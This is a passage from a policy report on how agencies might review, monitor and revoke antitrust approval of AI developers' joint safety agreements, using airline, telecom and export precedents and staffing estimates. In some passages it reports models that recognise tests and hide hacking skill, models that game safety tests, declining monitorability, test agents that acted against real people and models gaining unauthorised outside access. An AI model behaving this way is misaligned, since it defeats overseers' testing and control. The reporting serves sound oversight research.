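Economists at the Department of Justice (2009) compared fares on 65 transatlantic routes in the third quarter of 2008, adjusting for distance and the population at each end. Average nonstop fares were 15% higher on routes with one nonstop competitor than on routes with two. They were 6.6% higher with two competitors than with three, but few of the routes had three or more and the difference was not statistically significant. Because the economists compared different routes at one time, they did not observe how fares changed when a route lost a competitor.

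The Transportation Department emphasised passengers with connecting flights. When two airlines each carry a passenger for part of a trip, each adds its own mark-up and ignores the sales the other loses as a result, a problem economists call double marginalization. Airlines that share revenue have a reason to set one lower price for the whole trip. Studies of the 1990s had found lower connecting fares in alliances with antitrust immunity.

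The Justice Department replied that those studies never showed that immunity was necessary. In its own data for 2005 to 2008, alliances without immunity charged no more for connecting trips than alliances with it. The department added that airlines routinely shared flight codes, lounges and frequent-flyer programmes without immunity. United had made the same point in an earlier case, when it wanted the government to refuse immunity to its rivals Delta and Northwest.

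The Departments of Transportation and Justice criticised each other's studies, according to Economists Incorporated's *DOT and DOJ Provide Differing Views on Application by Continental Airlines*. In a parallel case, American Airlines and British Airways sponsored a report against the Justice Department's fare analysis, which they called "fundamentally flawed". The department replied in its *Appendix B* that the report contained numerous errors.

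Both departments could have been right about fares, because they were mostly describing different passengers. Immunity might raise the fare for someone flying nonstop to Lisbon and lower it for someone changing planes on the way to a smaller city. Under the law, the Transportation Department decided which effect mattered more.

### What the final order did with the advice

The Justice Department wanted ten more routes excluded from the immunity, and no immunity at all outside the transatlantic market. The Transportation Department excluded all but two of the ten routes, New York to Zurich and New York to Halifax. *Final Descent?* (Bradshaw and Patel 2009) reports that it also excluded all flights between the United States and Beijing. Its tentative order had excluded none of these. But the Transportation Department otherwise kept the immunity global, and Economists Incorporated note that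 the exclusions did not cover most corporate and group fares or promotional fares, although the Justice Department had wanted them to.

The Transportation Department largely overruled the Justice Department on its general argument, and Aviation Week's *US DOT 'not persuaded' by DOJ, grants ATI to CO/Star* described the whole result that way. But where the Justice Department could name a route and a likely fare increase, it usually got at least part of what it asked for. It had been less successful in 1996, when the Transportation Department excluded only three of the seven routes the Justice Department listed in another alliance.

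Better evidence might not have changed the rest of the order, because the Transportation Department also had a foreign policy goal. It had long granted immunity partly to persuade other governments to sign "open skies" agreements, which free airlines from government limits on routes and fares. The Justice Department pointed out that every government involved had already signed one. The Transportation Department replied that suddenly changing its approach would damage American credibility in future negotiations.

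It also had a good reply to the claim that the airlines exaggerated their legal risk. Bradshaw and Patel report that, according to the order, the Justice Department had refused to guarantee that it would not itself challenge the alliance's activities. An enforcer that calls immunity for AI developers unnecessary should at least be willing to send them a favourable business review letter.

The dispute did make clear to Congress who was responsible. According to Hogan Lovells, the leaders of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee told the Secretary of Transportation in October 2009 that they would examine whether his department should have the final say.

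### Substantial weight and the Bell companies

Congress gave the Justice Department's advice more legal force in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Bell companies, which dominated local telephone service in their regions, wanted to sell long-distance service there too. Under section 271 of the Communications Act, they first had to show the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), state by state, that they had opened their local markets to competitors. The Attorney General evaluated each application by any standard he or she thought appropriate, and the FCC had to give that evaluation "substantial weight".

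The advice was more useful than in the Star case because the FCC had time to consider it. The FCC had 90 days to decide on an application. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation Of Section 271 Applications* shows that the department usually filed its evaluation about five weeks after the application, which left the FCC almost two months. When Verizon applied for Maine on 21 March 2002, for example, the department filed its evaluation on 25 April and the FCC approved the application on 19 June.

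The Bell companies wanted the FCC to read "substantial weight" narrowly, but the FCC refused when it denied Ameritech's application for Michigan in 1997. Channel Futures' *FCC Denies Ameritech's Long Distance Application, Establishes Road Map for Future Requests* reports that the FCC held that it owed this weight to the Justice Department's views on every legal requirement they addressed, not only on the likely effect on long-distance competition. But the FCC insisted that it alone could decide whether the facts met the requirements.

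The FCC's *BOC Authorization to Provide In-region, InterLATA Services Under Sections 271 and 272* lists 39 applications.

| Filed | Approved | Denied | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1999–2003 | 25 | 0 | 8 |

The Justice Department's list gives the date of each evaluation but not the recommendation, so it does not show how many applications the department opposed or how often the FCC disagreed. After 1998 the FCC denied no applications, but companies withdrew eight, most of them in the last few days of the 90-day review. They later won approval in all of those states. Most likely, they learned from the department or the FCC what was missing, withdrew to avoid a formal denial and reapplied with a better case.

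Section 271 thus gave companies a reason to fix problems that might have remained after a single yes-or-no decision. But the process could take years. SBC's application for Oklahoma failed in June 1997 and succeeded only in January 2001. A delay that long would do more harm when developers are trying to hold back a dangerous model than when a company is waiting to enter a new market.

The phrase "substantial weight" has little effect if the deciding agency is unwilling to listen. An appeals court upheld the first approval, for New York. AT&T, which had challenged it, said the judges had given the FCC considerable deference (Channel Futures). The advice probably counted for more than in the Star case because it came early and because both agencies were asking whether local markets were open. In the Star case, the Transportation Department was also thinking about foreign governments.

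### Dividing the questions for AI

CAISI and the Justice Department have different expertise, so Congress could assign them different questions. CAISI would decide whether the danger exists and whether the restriction reduces it, and the Justice Department would decide whether the restriction is wider than it needs to be.

For the 60-day agreement, CAISI would examine whether models over the cyber-capability threshold can help someone break into hospital networks, and whether testing and repairing them lowers the risk. The Justice Department would check that the agreement applies only to models over the threshold, that it does not restrict a fifth company, and that the developers do not exchange prices or launch plans. An antitrust lawyer can check most of this without knowing how the tests work.

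Either agency could still block the agreement, but only on the questions assigned to it. The Justice Department could not reject it on the ground that an official doubted AI is dangerous, and CAISI could not reject it to help the Commerce Department promote sales of American models abroad. CAISI might be tempted to disguise such a commercial objection as a technical one, so it should have to publish as much of its evidence as security allows.

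The division would not work for every question. For example, how much a delay reduces danger depends partly on the market. If a developer outside the agreement is about to release an equally capable model, attackers can use that one, so holding back the other four achieves little. CAISI can compare the models, but the Justice Department may know more about who is likely to enter the market and when.

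### Why 60 days?

The length of the delay is the hardest part of the decision to divide between the enforcer and the technical agency, because it affects both how much danger remains and how long customers wait. Suppose CAISI estimates that releasing the models untested would cause $100 million of expected damage, and that this figure falls as testers find weaknesses and developers repair them. As in the earlier example, the full delay costs customers $20 million, or about $6.7 million for every 20 days.

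| Length of delay | Expected damage still left | Damage prevented by the last 20 days | Cost to customers of the last 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $30 million | $70 million | $6.7 million |
| 40 days | $10 million | $20 million | $6.7 million |
| 60 days | $5 million | $5 million | $6.7 million |

On these figures the delay should end after 40 days, because the last 20 days cost more than the damage they prevent. If the untested models would instead cause $200 million of damage, and testing reduced it at the same rate, the last 20 days would prevent $10 million and the full 60 would be worthwhile. The Justice Department therefore needs CAISI's estimate of the danger to judge whether 60 days is "wider than needed", and CAISI has to put a value on the customers' time before it can recommend a length.

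A CAISI engineer and an antitrust lawyer could agree on every fact and still disagree about how many days are "needed", because they differ on how much risk the public should accept. The engineer might say 60 because the tests still find weaknesses on day 50, while the lawyer might say 40 are enough because few weaknesses remain by then. Their jobs also bias them, since people will blame CAISI for an attack and the Justice Department for a cartel.

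The delay needed for testing also depends on CAISI's resources. With twice as many testers, CAISI might finish in 40 days what now takes 60, so the longer delay may be necessary only because Congress gave the agency too little money. The Justice Department should be able to say so in its decision, even if it has to accept the longer delay for now.

### Rules for disagreement and deadlines

To avoid a dispute between the agencies over the length, CAISI could report the remaining danger for several possible lengths, as in the table, and the Justice Department could choose among them. The Justice Department alone would then be answerable for the trade-off. However, CAISI may have little basis for its dollar figures, which would make them seem more precise than they are. A rough ranking of the risks would often be a more honest summary of what CAISI knows.

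CAISI's findings about the danger should bind the Justice Department, which could ask CAISI once to reconsider them. Otherwise, antitrust lawyers would repeat the technical review with less knowledge. The drawback is that the Justice Department could not correct CAISI if CAISI made a serious mistake or became too close to the developers.

Both agencies should start on the day they receive the application. For a standing agreement, CAISI might report within 60 days and the Justice Department decide within 90, as the FCC did. The Justice Department would waste some work on agreements that CAISI then rejects, but it could not wait until the other agency had publicly taken a position, as happened in the Star case. Developers should also have to answer only one set of questions. Congress has already told the Transportation Department to agree with the Antitrust Division on how to avoid duplicate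 reviews of some airline joint ventures. A shared file would save time but expose trade secrets to more officials.

The effect of a missed deadline should depend on which agency misses it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the agreement should not take effect, because nobody in government has confirmed that there is a danger. An understaffed CAISI could then block a useful agreement by falling behind, although provisional protection would still cover an emergency. If CAISI has confirmed the danger and the Justice Department misses its deadline, the agreement should take effect for one year. Customers might have to put up with an unnecessarily broad restriction for that year.

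If the developers want to delay a release by 60 days and the Justice Department accepts only 40, the 40-day delay should start at once while they argue about the rest. This would keep a dangerous model off the market during the dispute. But the shorter delay might end before the tests do, and an official who wanted to weaken an agreement could offer a delay that he or she knew was too short to be useful.

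The President can settle any remaining dispute, since both agencies belong to the executive branch. Congress could require the President to do so in a signed, published order within ten days. That would encourage developers to lobby the White House, as companies reportedly did in the Live Nation case, but they would at least know that the President's name would be on the result.

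## What expertise and staff would reviewing AI safety agreements take?

Officials reviewing the 60-day agreement would have to establish five things, and no single profession could establish them all.

| What the reviewers must establish | Who could judge it | What they would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Model testers and specialists in cyberattacks | The unreleased models, including versions with weakened safeguards; classified reports on attackers |
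| The delay reduces it | Security engineers | How quickly hospitals and others can repair their systems; what models outside the agreement can do |
| A narrower restriction would not do | Testers and antitrust lawyers together | The draft agreement, the test timetable and the alternatives the developers rejected |
| What the delay costs competition | Economists | Sales, release plans and customers' comments |
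| Outsiders can check compliance | Auditors, and engineers who know how companies train models | Records of computing use and release decisions |

CAISI already has some of the access that the technical work requires. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting CAISI test unreleased models, some with reduced safeguards, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). These arrangements are voluntary, and while companies that want a certificate have a reason to cooperate, a company outside the agreement does not. To judge whether the delay would achieve anything, CAISI needs to know what that company's model can do.

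### How hard is it to measure the danger?

The 60-day agreement covers a danger that is fairly easy to measure, because testers can build a copy of a hospital network and see whether a model breaks in. Reviewers would find it much harder to judge an agreement to hold back models that might escape human control. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on safety tests only because its training taught it to game them.

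METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 checking Anthropic's claims about such risks. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, but Anthropic rates two of them as showing only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on how far they rely on the same evidence, and an antitrust lawyer could not judge that.

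*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review of this part as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For its May review of another part of Anthropic's previous report, METR also saw some non-public material. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one (METR, 2026). Reviewers can catch an error like that only if they see the underlying data.

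METR had much more access for its November reviews but still could not settle the main questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Government reviewers should expect the same difficulty, even with full access and good staff.

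Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. In the 60-day example, a model might deliberately hide its hacking skill and so stay below the threshold.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common safeguard in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

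The tests can be dangerous too. In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had several teams improve security. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing only around 1 October. If CAISI had to pause its tests for that long, most of a 60-day delay could pass without any testing.

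### Perplexity as a yardstick

A simple measure of capability would reduce the work. When Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *N* words and gives each correct next word a probability *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Its perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

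Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight scores 8, and one that gives it one in four scores 4. A few engineers could calculate the score quickly, and two agencies using the same text would get the same result.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Such training could make a model better at breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text, so the model would become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

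Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his objection is convincing. Perplexity might still be useful as a rough first check, but officials would need experts who could recognise when a developer had improved a model in ways the score does not capture. Those experts' work is getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

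### Present capacity

| Body | Resources | Relevant workload |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year; no permanent director | More than 40 model evaluations by May 2026 |
| AISI (UK) | About eight times CAISI's budget | Tests of models before release; research on monitoring them |
| Antitrust Division | Short of staff | Fewer than five requests for letters a year from 2009 to 2019, besides its cartel and merger cases |
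| Federal Maritime Commission | Five commissioners and their staff | Filed agreements, with 45 days for each review |

The budget figures for CAISI and its British counterpart come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also reports that CAISI, now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has lost staff and stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The move might give CAISI more influence but would take experienced managers away from a very small organisation.

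Congress may give CAISI much more money. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate House draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which analyzes OpenAI's June plan. Khan thinks the main constraints at that level would be hiring experts who could earn more in industry and obtaining secure facilities for classified work. Computing power would be less of a constraint, because running a model for tests costs far less than training one.

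Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but developers could release them anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan warns that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If a safety agreement could not take effect until CAISI had confirmed the danger, a staff shortage would leave each of the four developers to decide alone whether to release its model.

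### An estimate of the workload

Nobody has run such a programme, so the estimate below depends on assumptions. Six developers joined a White House accord on AI safety in 2026, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The estimate assumes that each of them releases four models a year that need testing, and that together the six submit four new agreements and eight amendments.

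Testing a model might take six people four weeks, or 24 staff weeks. METR had less time for its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, with ten business days of access, and relied heavily on information from Anthropic (METR 2026). Suppose also that reviewing a new agreement takes 60 staff weeks, divided between CAISI and the Justice Department, and that reviewing an amendment takes 10.

| Work | Number a year | Staff weeks each | Total staff weeks |
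|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | 24 | 24 | 576 |
| New agreements | 4 | 60 | 240 |
| Amendments | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| **All work** | | | **896** |

If each person works 44 weeks a year, the programme needs about 20 people. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | People needed, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested per developer each year | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 to 47 |
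| Staff weeks per model test | 12 | 24 | 48 | 14 to 33 |
| Developers | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 to 29 |
| New agreements a year | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 to 29 |
| Staff weeks per new agreement | 30 | 60 | 120 | 18 to 26 |
| Amendments a year | 2 | 8 | 20 | 19 to 23 |

Staffing depends most on how many models need testing. Companies release new versions often, so that number depends largely on which versions require a new test. Testing only models that are clearly more capable than the last one CAISI checked could save more work than simplifying the legal review. CAISI already tests many models, and if it would run all 24 tests anyway, certifying agreements would add only 320 staff weeks, or about seven people.

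These yearly averages don't show the effect of deadlines, however. Suppose officials have 30 days for every review, and in one month four developers finish models and also submit a new agreement. The tests would occupy 24 people and the agreement another 15, for a total of 39. Such a month is quite likely, because rivals are most interested in a mutual delay when they are all about to release something. If officials had 90 days for the new agreement, they would need only five people on it at a time, for a total of 29. Both totals may be too low, because an economist cannot fill in for a model tester.

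If each person costs $400,000 a year, including secure computing, a permanent staff of 39 would cost about $16 million a year. That is more than CAISI's budget but about a sixth of the amount in the House draft. If Congress funded the draft in full, finding a few dozen qualified people with no stake in the result would be harder than paying for them.

### Where to find the people

Higher pay is the most direct remedy. OpenAI suggested using the flexible hiring rules from CHIPS for America, the government's semiconductor programme. Khan replies that these rules speed up hiring but do not close the pay gap with industry. She also points out that almost everyone with the right experience has worked for a leading developer, so some conflicts of interest are unavoidable. A tester may own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. Congress could require testers to sell such shares, stay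 out of cases that involve a recent employer, and wait a year before joining any company whose agreement they reviewed, though each rule would discourage some good candidates.

Temporary staff could help in the busiest months. Engineers on loan from developers would know the technology best, but they would also see rivals' unreleased models and take that knowledge back to their own companies, when the programme is supposed to keep such information from competitors. Staff from the NSA or the national laboratories would pose less of this risk, but if an emergency caused the extra work, their own agencies might need them too.

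Outside evaluators are another source of temporary help. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff to act as a check and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

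The terms of METR's work in 2026 partly support this criticism. Anthropic could edit METR's text on Mythos 5.1 and veto the October review, though it removed nothing from the review. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did so mainly to avoid helping other developers. METR still published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so personal ties did not make METR uncritical. Congress could solve much of the problem by having the government choose and pay the evaluators and giving them a legal right to see the evidence.

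ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal AI regulation, would start with government examiners because there is no healthy market of independent evaluators yet. Private firms could help later, once there was more work than government staff could handle. The same order seems right for reviewing safety agreements. A permanent team of about 20 could handle an average month, and contracted evaluators could help in the busiest months.

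Applicants could pay for some of this. At the same $400,000 per person, reviewing a new agreement would cost about $550,000, compared with the $3,980 that ocean carriers pay to file one. A start-up might not be able to afford the full cost. An agency that depended on fees would also have a reason to please applicants. Congress could reduce both problems by basing fees on applicants' revenue, charging the same fee whether the agency approves or refuses an agreement, and funding the agency's basic staff from general taxation.

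AI models can read far more evidence than people can. After several Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). People would have needed about 85 working years to review them at one minute each. But an earlier AI search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident.

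Using a developer's own model to review evidence about that developer also creates a conflict of interest, as when Claude reviewed evidence for Anthropic's August risk report. A rival's model would not be neutral either, since the rival might gain if the government refused to approve the agreement. The government could run models from at least two developers on its own computers, compare their findings, and have people check a random sample of the transcripts that none of the models had flagged.

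## How are approved agreements monitored, changed and revoked?

An agency that approves an agreement relies partly on forecasts. For the 60-day delay, it would assume that CAISI needs the time, that no outside developer is about to release an equally dangerous model, and that the four companies will comply with the agreement. Any of these could prove wrong within weeks.

| Procedure | What officials receive or see | Changing the agreement | How protection ends |
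|---|---|---|---|
| Export certificate | An annual report that updates the application | Holders must report relevant changes; new conduct needs an amended certificate | Commerce revokes or narrows the certificate |
| Ocean carriers' agreement | Minutes of meetings; quarterly reports from the most powerful groups | A new filing, usually with another 45-day wait | The FMC wins an injunction, or the carriers end the agreement |
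| Airline alliance | Whatever the approval order requires | Immunity covers only the approved transaction | The Transportation Department withdraws it |
| Australian authorisation | Whatever its conditions require | The ACCC can approve minor variations; larger changes need a replacement | It expires, or the ACCC revokes it |
| Exemption under Regulation 17 | Whatever its conditions required | A substantially different agreement needed a new exemption | It expired, or the European Commission revoked it |
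| Section 708 agreement | Every meeting, because a federal employee attends; the companies' records | The sponsor or the Attorney General can change it | It expires after five years unless renewed, or either official ends it |

Most of these tools are too slow to monitor a 60-day delay in releasing a model. An exporter's annual report under 15 U.S.C. 4018 might arrive months after the delay had ended. Quarterly reports would be little better, since a model held back from 1 January would be on sale in early March, before the quarter ended. Ocean carriers must file minutes within 21 days of a meeting, which is soon enough to be useful, but they write the minutes themselves. A federal employee who attends the meeting hears the discussion directly, but doesn't hear private phone calls between executives afterward.

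Agencies also need legal grounds to change or revoke an approval. Under 15 U.S.C. 4014, Commerce must revoke or narrow a certificate if it or the Attorney General determines that the exports no longer meet the four standards, but only after giving written notice and waiting at least 30 days. The ACCC can revoke an authorisation if the applicants gave it materially false information or broke a condition, or if circumstances have materially changed. Regulation 17 had similar grounds, plus abuse of the exemption.

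A broken condition is usually the easiest of these to prove. Anyone can check whether a company filed a report on time, but an official must study the market to show that a delay has become harmful.

### The Delta and Aeroméxico venture

The US Transportation Department tried for more than two and a half years to withdraw antitrust immunity from an alliance between Delta and Aeroméxico, but failed. In December 2016, it had allowed the two airlines to set fares and schedules together on flights between the United States and Mexico. It was worried because they would control almost half of the slots (permissions to take off or land at a set time) at Mexico City's main airport, and because the Mexican government's way of allocating slots was opaque.

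The department therefore attached conditions. The airlines had to give up 24 pairs of slots in Mexico City and four at New York's Kennedy airport to competitors. Their immunity would last five years, after which they would have to apply again from the beginning.

In 2020 the department extended the immunity until it had decided on a renewal, provided that the airlines applied by March 2022. They did, and the department suspended work on the application two weeks later, which left the immunity, originally limited to five years, with no fixed end date.

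According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Supplemental Order to Show Cause* (2025), Mexico cut the airport's capacity in 2022 and took slots from competing airlines. In 2023 it expelled cargo-only airlines, which helped passenger airlines that also carry freight, such as Delta and Aeroméxico. The department concluded that the two airlines now had an unfair advantage in a market that others could not enter.

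The department also admitted in the order that the main condition had failed. Competitors were still using only about six of the 24 pairs of slots in Mexico City, and every US airline that had received some had stopped using them. The department wrote that it had "erred" in thinking the slots would be enough.

The benefits also fell short of what was promised. Delta and Aeroméxico had planned a joint hub in Los Angeles, but the number of Mexican destinations they served from there fell from 11 in 2015 to five in June 2025. Between 2015 and 2024, they increased their seats between the United States and Mexico by 18%, while other airlines increased theirs by 70%.

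The growth figures are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the period included the pandemic and a US safety ruling that stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States from May 2021 to September 2023. The comparison with other airlines also doesn't show how much the two airlines would have grown without immunity. The failed slot condition is better evidence, because the department could count the slots competitors were using.

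In January 2024 the department proposed ending the immunity, and in July 2025 it did so again with fuller reasons. Its final order of 15 September 2025 gave the airlines until 1 January 2026 to separate their operations. Travel Weekly's *Delta and Aeromexico ordered to dissolve their joint venture* reports that this was more than two months longer than the department had proposed, partly to avoid disrupting holiday travel.

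### The airlines' reliance argument

Delta and Aeroméxico objected that they had built their business around the approval. They predicted that ending it would put 21 routes at risk, and an economist they hired estimated the harm at more than $800 million.

The department had a strong legal answer, because in 2016 the airlines had accepted in writing both the time limit and the department's power to withdraw the immunity. They had argued then that the limit was unnecessary because the department could withdraw immunity at any time. The department also doubted the $800 million estimate, which assumed that the airlines would park the aircraft from cancelled routes instead of flying them elsewhere. The list of routes at risk came mainly from Delta's own planners.

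The U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged that Delta and Aeroméxico would have to spend money to end their coordination on prices and routes. But the airlines could still sell seats on each other's flights and link their frequent-flyer programmes, and Delta would keep its 20% stake in Aeroméxico.

Written consent makes it hard for a company to claim that a withdrawal was unfair. The withdrawal is still disruptive, and the disruption probably grew with each year that the department waited. AI developers could hardly make the same argument about a single 60-day delay, which is easy to undo, but they might if they had planned a year of releases around a standing agreement.

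### The court's ruling

The airlines challenged the order in the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in October 2025. The court suspended the order in November, before it took effect, and vacated it on 20 August 2026.

Judge Branch (2026), in *Delta Air Lines Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation*, gave two reasons. First, the department had examined both the whole market between two countries and the routes between pairs of cities in every earlier case, but this time it relied on conditions at one Mexico City airport, which accounts for 21% of flights between the United States and Mexico. Second, it did not explain why its analysis of the other routes was still accurate after nine years, or why the problems at the airport outweighed everything else.

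The department had also said that Mexico's compliance with an "open skies" agreement was necessary for immunity. Yet it had granted immunity to two ventures between American and Japanese airlines that used Tokyo's Haneda airport, even though the open skies agreement with Japan did not fully cover that airport.

Judge Rosenbaum agreed only with the second reason. She thought that an agency that has already studied a venture in full and continued to monitor it may concentrate on the problems it identified at the start. Her rule seems more practical, because under the majority's approach an agency that wants to withdraw an approval over one serious problem must either repeat most of its original work or justify not doing so.

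The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) points out in *Airline Joint Ventures and the Single Market Rule* that the ruling also differs from merger law, under which a merger that harms competition in one market is unlawful even if it brings benefits in others.

The department's rules already required the airlines to justify keeping their immunity, but the order still failed in court because courts also check whether an agency explained its decision and treated similar companies alike. Putting the burden of proof on AI developers would therefore achieve little unless Congress also specified what an agency must study before revoking a certificate.

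The venture still has its approval and immunity. The court did not decide whether the venture deserves them, and the department could issue a new order with a full market analysis, according to DLA Piper's *Eleventh Circuit vacates DOT order terminating the Delta–Aeroméxico joint venture’s approval* (2026). But the department's case for ending them has become weaker. In May 2026 Mexico agreed to guarantee that US airlines could request and use slots at the airport. In October the department lifted separate restrictions on Mexican airlines because Mexico had addressed its concerns, as CAPA's *US DoT revokes order restricting services between Mexico and the US* reports. By then, the immunity had been in place for almost ten years, although it was granted for five.

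### Why agencies rarely revoke approvals

Commerce revoked at least seven export certificates between 1998 and 2009, at least five of them because the holder failed to file an annual report. Trans World Products, for example, received its certificate in February 1984 and lost it for that reason in 2006, according to the International Trade Administration. Such revocations take effect 30 days after publication, and the company can appeal to a district court within those 30 days.

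These cases are better evidence about Commerce's record-keeping than about competition. The holders may have stopped exporting and forgotten about their certificates. One official with a list can easily spot a missing report, but finding out whether exporters have started to fix prices at home takes an investigation, and the programme has little money for that.

Ending a shipping agreement is harder still, and the FMC sued only once in its first 24 years under the 1984 act. Withdrawals of airline immunity also seem rare, since Judge Rosenbaum noted that the majority cited no earlier one to compare with the Delta case. There is no ready count of revocations for Australian authorisations or Regulation 17 exemptions. Both normally expire, so an authority with doubts can often wait and refuse to renew them.

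Companies' reliance on an approval gives officials another reason to delay revoking it. Airlines will describe in detail the harm from ending an alliance, while few passengers will notice the benefit. Officials who revoke an approval may also have to admit that they were wrong to grant it, as the Transportation Department did over the slots.

Most approved agreements may also be harmless, but an agency that seldom looks for harm will seldom find any.

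### Past conduct, lies and broken terms

Revocation usually affects only the future. Exporters and ocean carriers remain protected for what they did within the terms of an approval while it was in force. Under Regulation 17, the European Commission could revoke an exemption retroactively, but only if the companies had broken an obligation, supplied incorrect information or abused the exemption. If it revoked an exemption because the facts had changed, the revocation applied only to the future.

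That distinction is fair because companies can avoid lying and breaking their promises, but they cannot prevent a foreign government from closing an airport to their rivals.

The table applies the export certificate's rules to the 60-day delay, using the earlier figure of $20 million in customer losses. It assumes the customers can prove an antitrust violation for any period without protection.

| What happens | Days without protection | Loss in those days | Treble damages |
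|---|---|---|---|
| The agency revokes on day 40 because the facts have changed, and the developers release their models at once | 0 | None | None |
| The developers hold their models until day 75 | 15 | $5 million | $15 million |
| The developers obtained the certificate by fraud and hold their models for 60 days | 60 | $20 million | $60 million |

When companies exceed the terms of an export certificate, all four kinds of plaintiff can sue over the conduct it doesn't cover. The same is true of an airline alliance, because its immunity covers only the transaction that the department approved.

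Shipping law is more lenient towards carriers. In *In re Vehicle Carrier Services Antitrust Litigation* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of customers' suits against carriers accused of secretly fixing the price of shipping cars. The carriers had never filed the alleged agreements, but the shipping statute bars private antitrust suits over conduct that the statute itself prohibits. The Justice Department could still prosecute. Congress should not copy this rule for AI, since customers may be the first to notice that a delay has gone on too long.

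If several companies share a certificate and one fakes its test results, voiding the certificate for everyone would punish the companies that believed those results. To protect themselves, companies might demand to inspect one another's evidence, and so exchange far more information than the agreement requires. Congress could avoid this by removing protection only from companies that lied or knew of the lie.

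### Conditions for the 60-day delay

An approval of the 60-day agreement could include the following conditions. The last column considers whether inspectors could check each one with present methods.

| Subject | Draft condition | Can inspectors verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "A delay begins only when CAISI confirms that a model has crossed the cyber-capability threshold." | Partly. CAISI can confirm a high score, but a model might hide its skill. |
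| End date | "The delay ends when CAISI completes its tests, and after 60 days at the latest. This approval expires after one year." | Yes. Inspectors can compare CAISI's dates with the release date. |
| Information | "Developers tell one another only which models are on hold and the test results. They send all other information to CAISI." | Partly. Inspectors can read an official channel, but private calls leave little trace. |
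| New developers | "Any developer may join on the same terms within 14 days of asking. No developer needs to join in order to sell, host or buy AI models." | Mostly. A developer that the others turn away has every reason to complain, but quiet pressure on a cloud company is harder to detect. |
| Log | "Each developer records every decision about a model on hold and every contact with another party about it. Inspectors may read the log at any time." | Partly. They can compare four logs, but all four companies could leave out the same call. |
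| Material change | "Developers report within two working days any breach, or any new fact that affects the danger or the need for the delay." | Partly. A rival's release is public, but a developer's private discovery is not. |

The end date is the easiest condition to check and the most important for customers. To avoid what happened with Delta and Aeroméxico, a pending renewal should not extend the approval indefinitely. One 60-day extension would protect developers from a slow agency without making the approval permanent.

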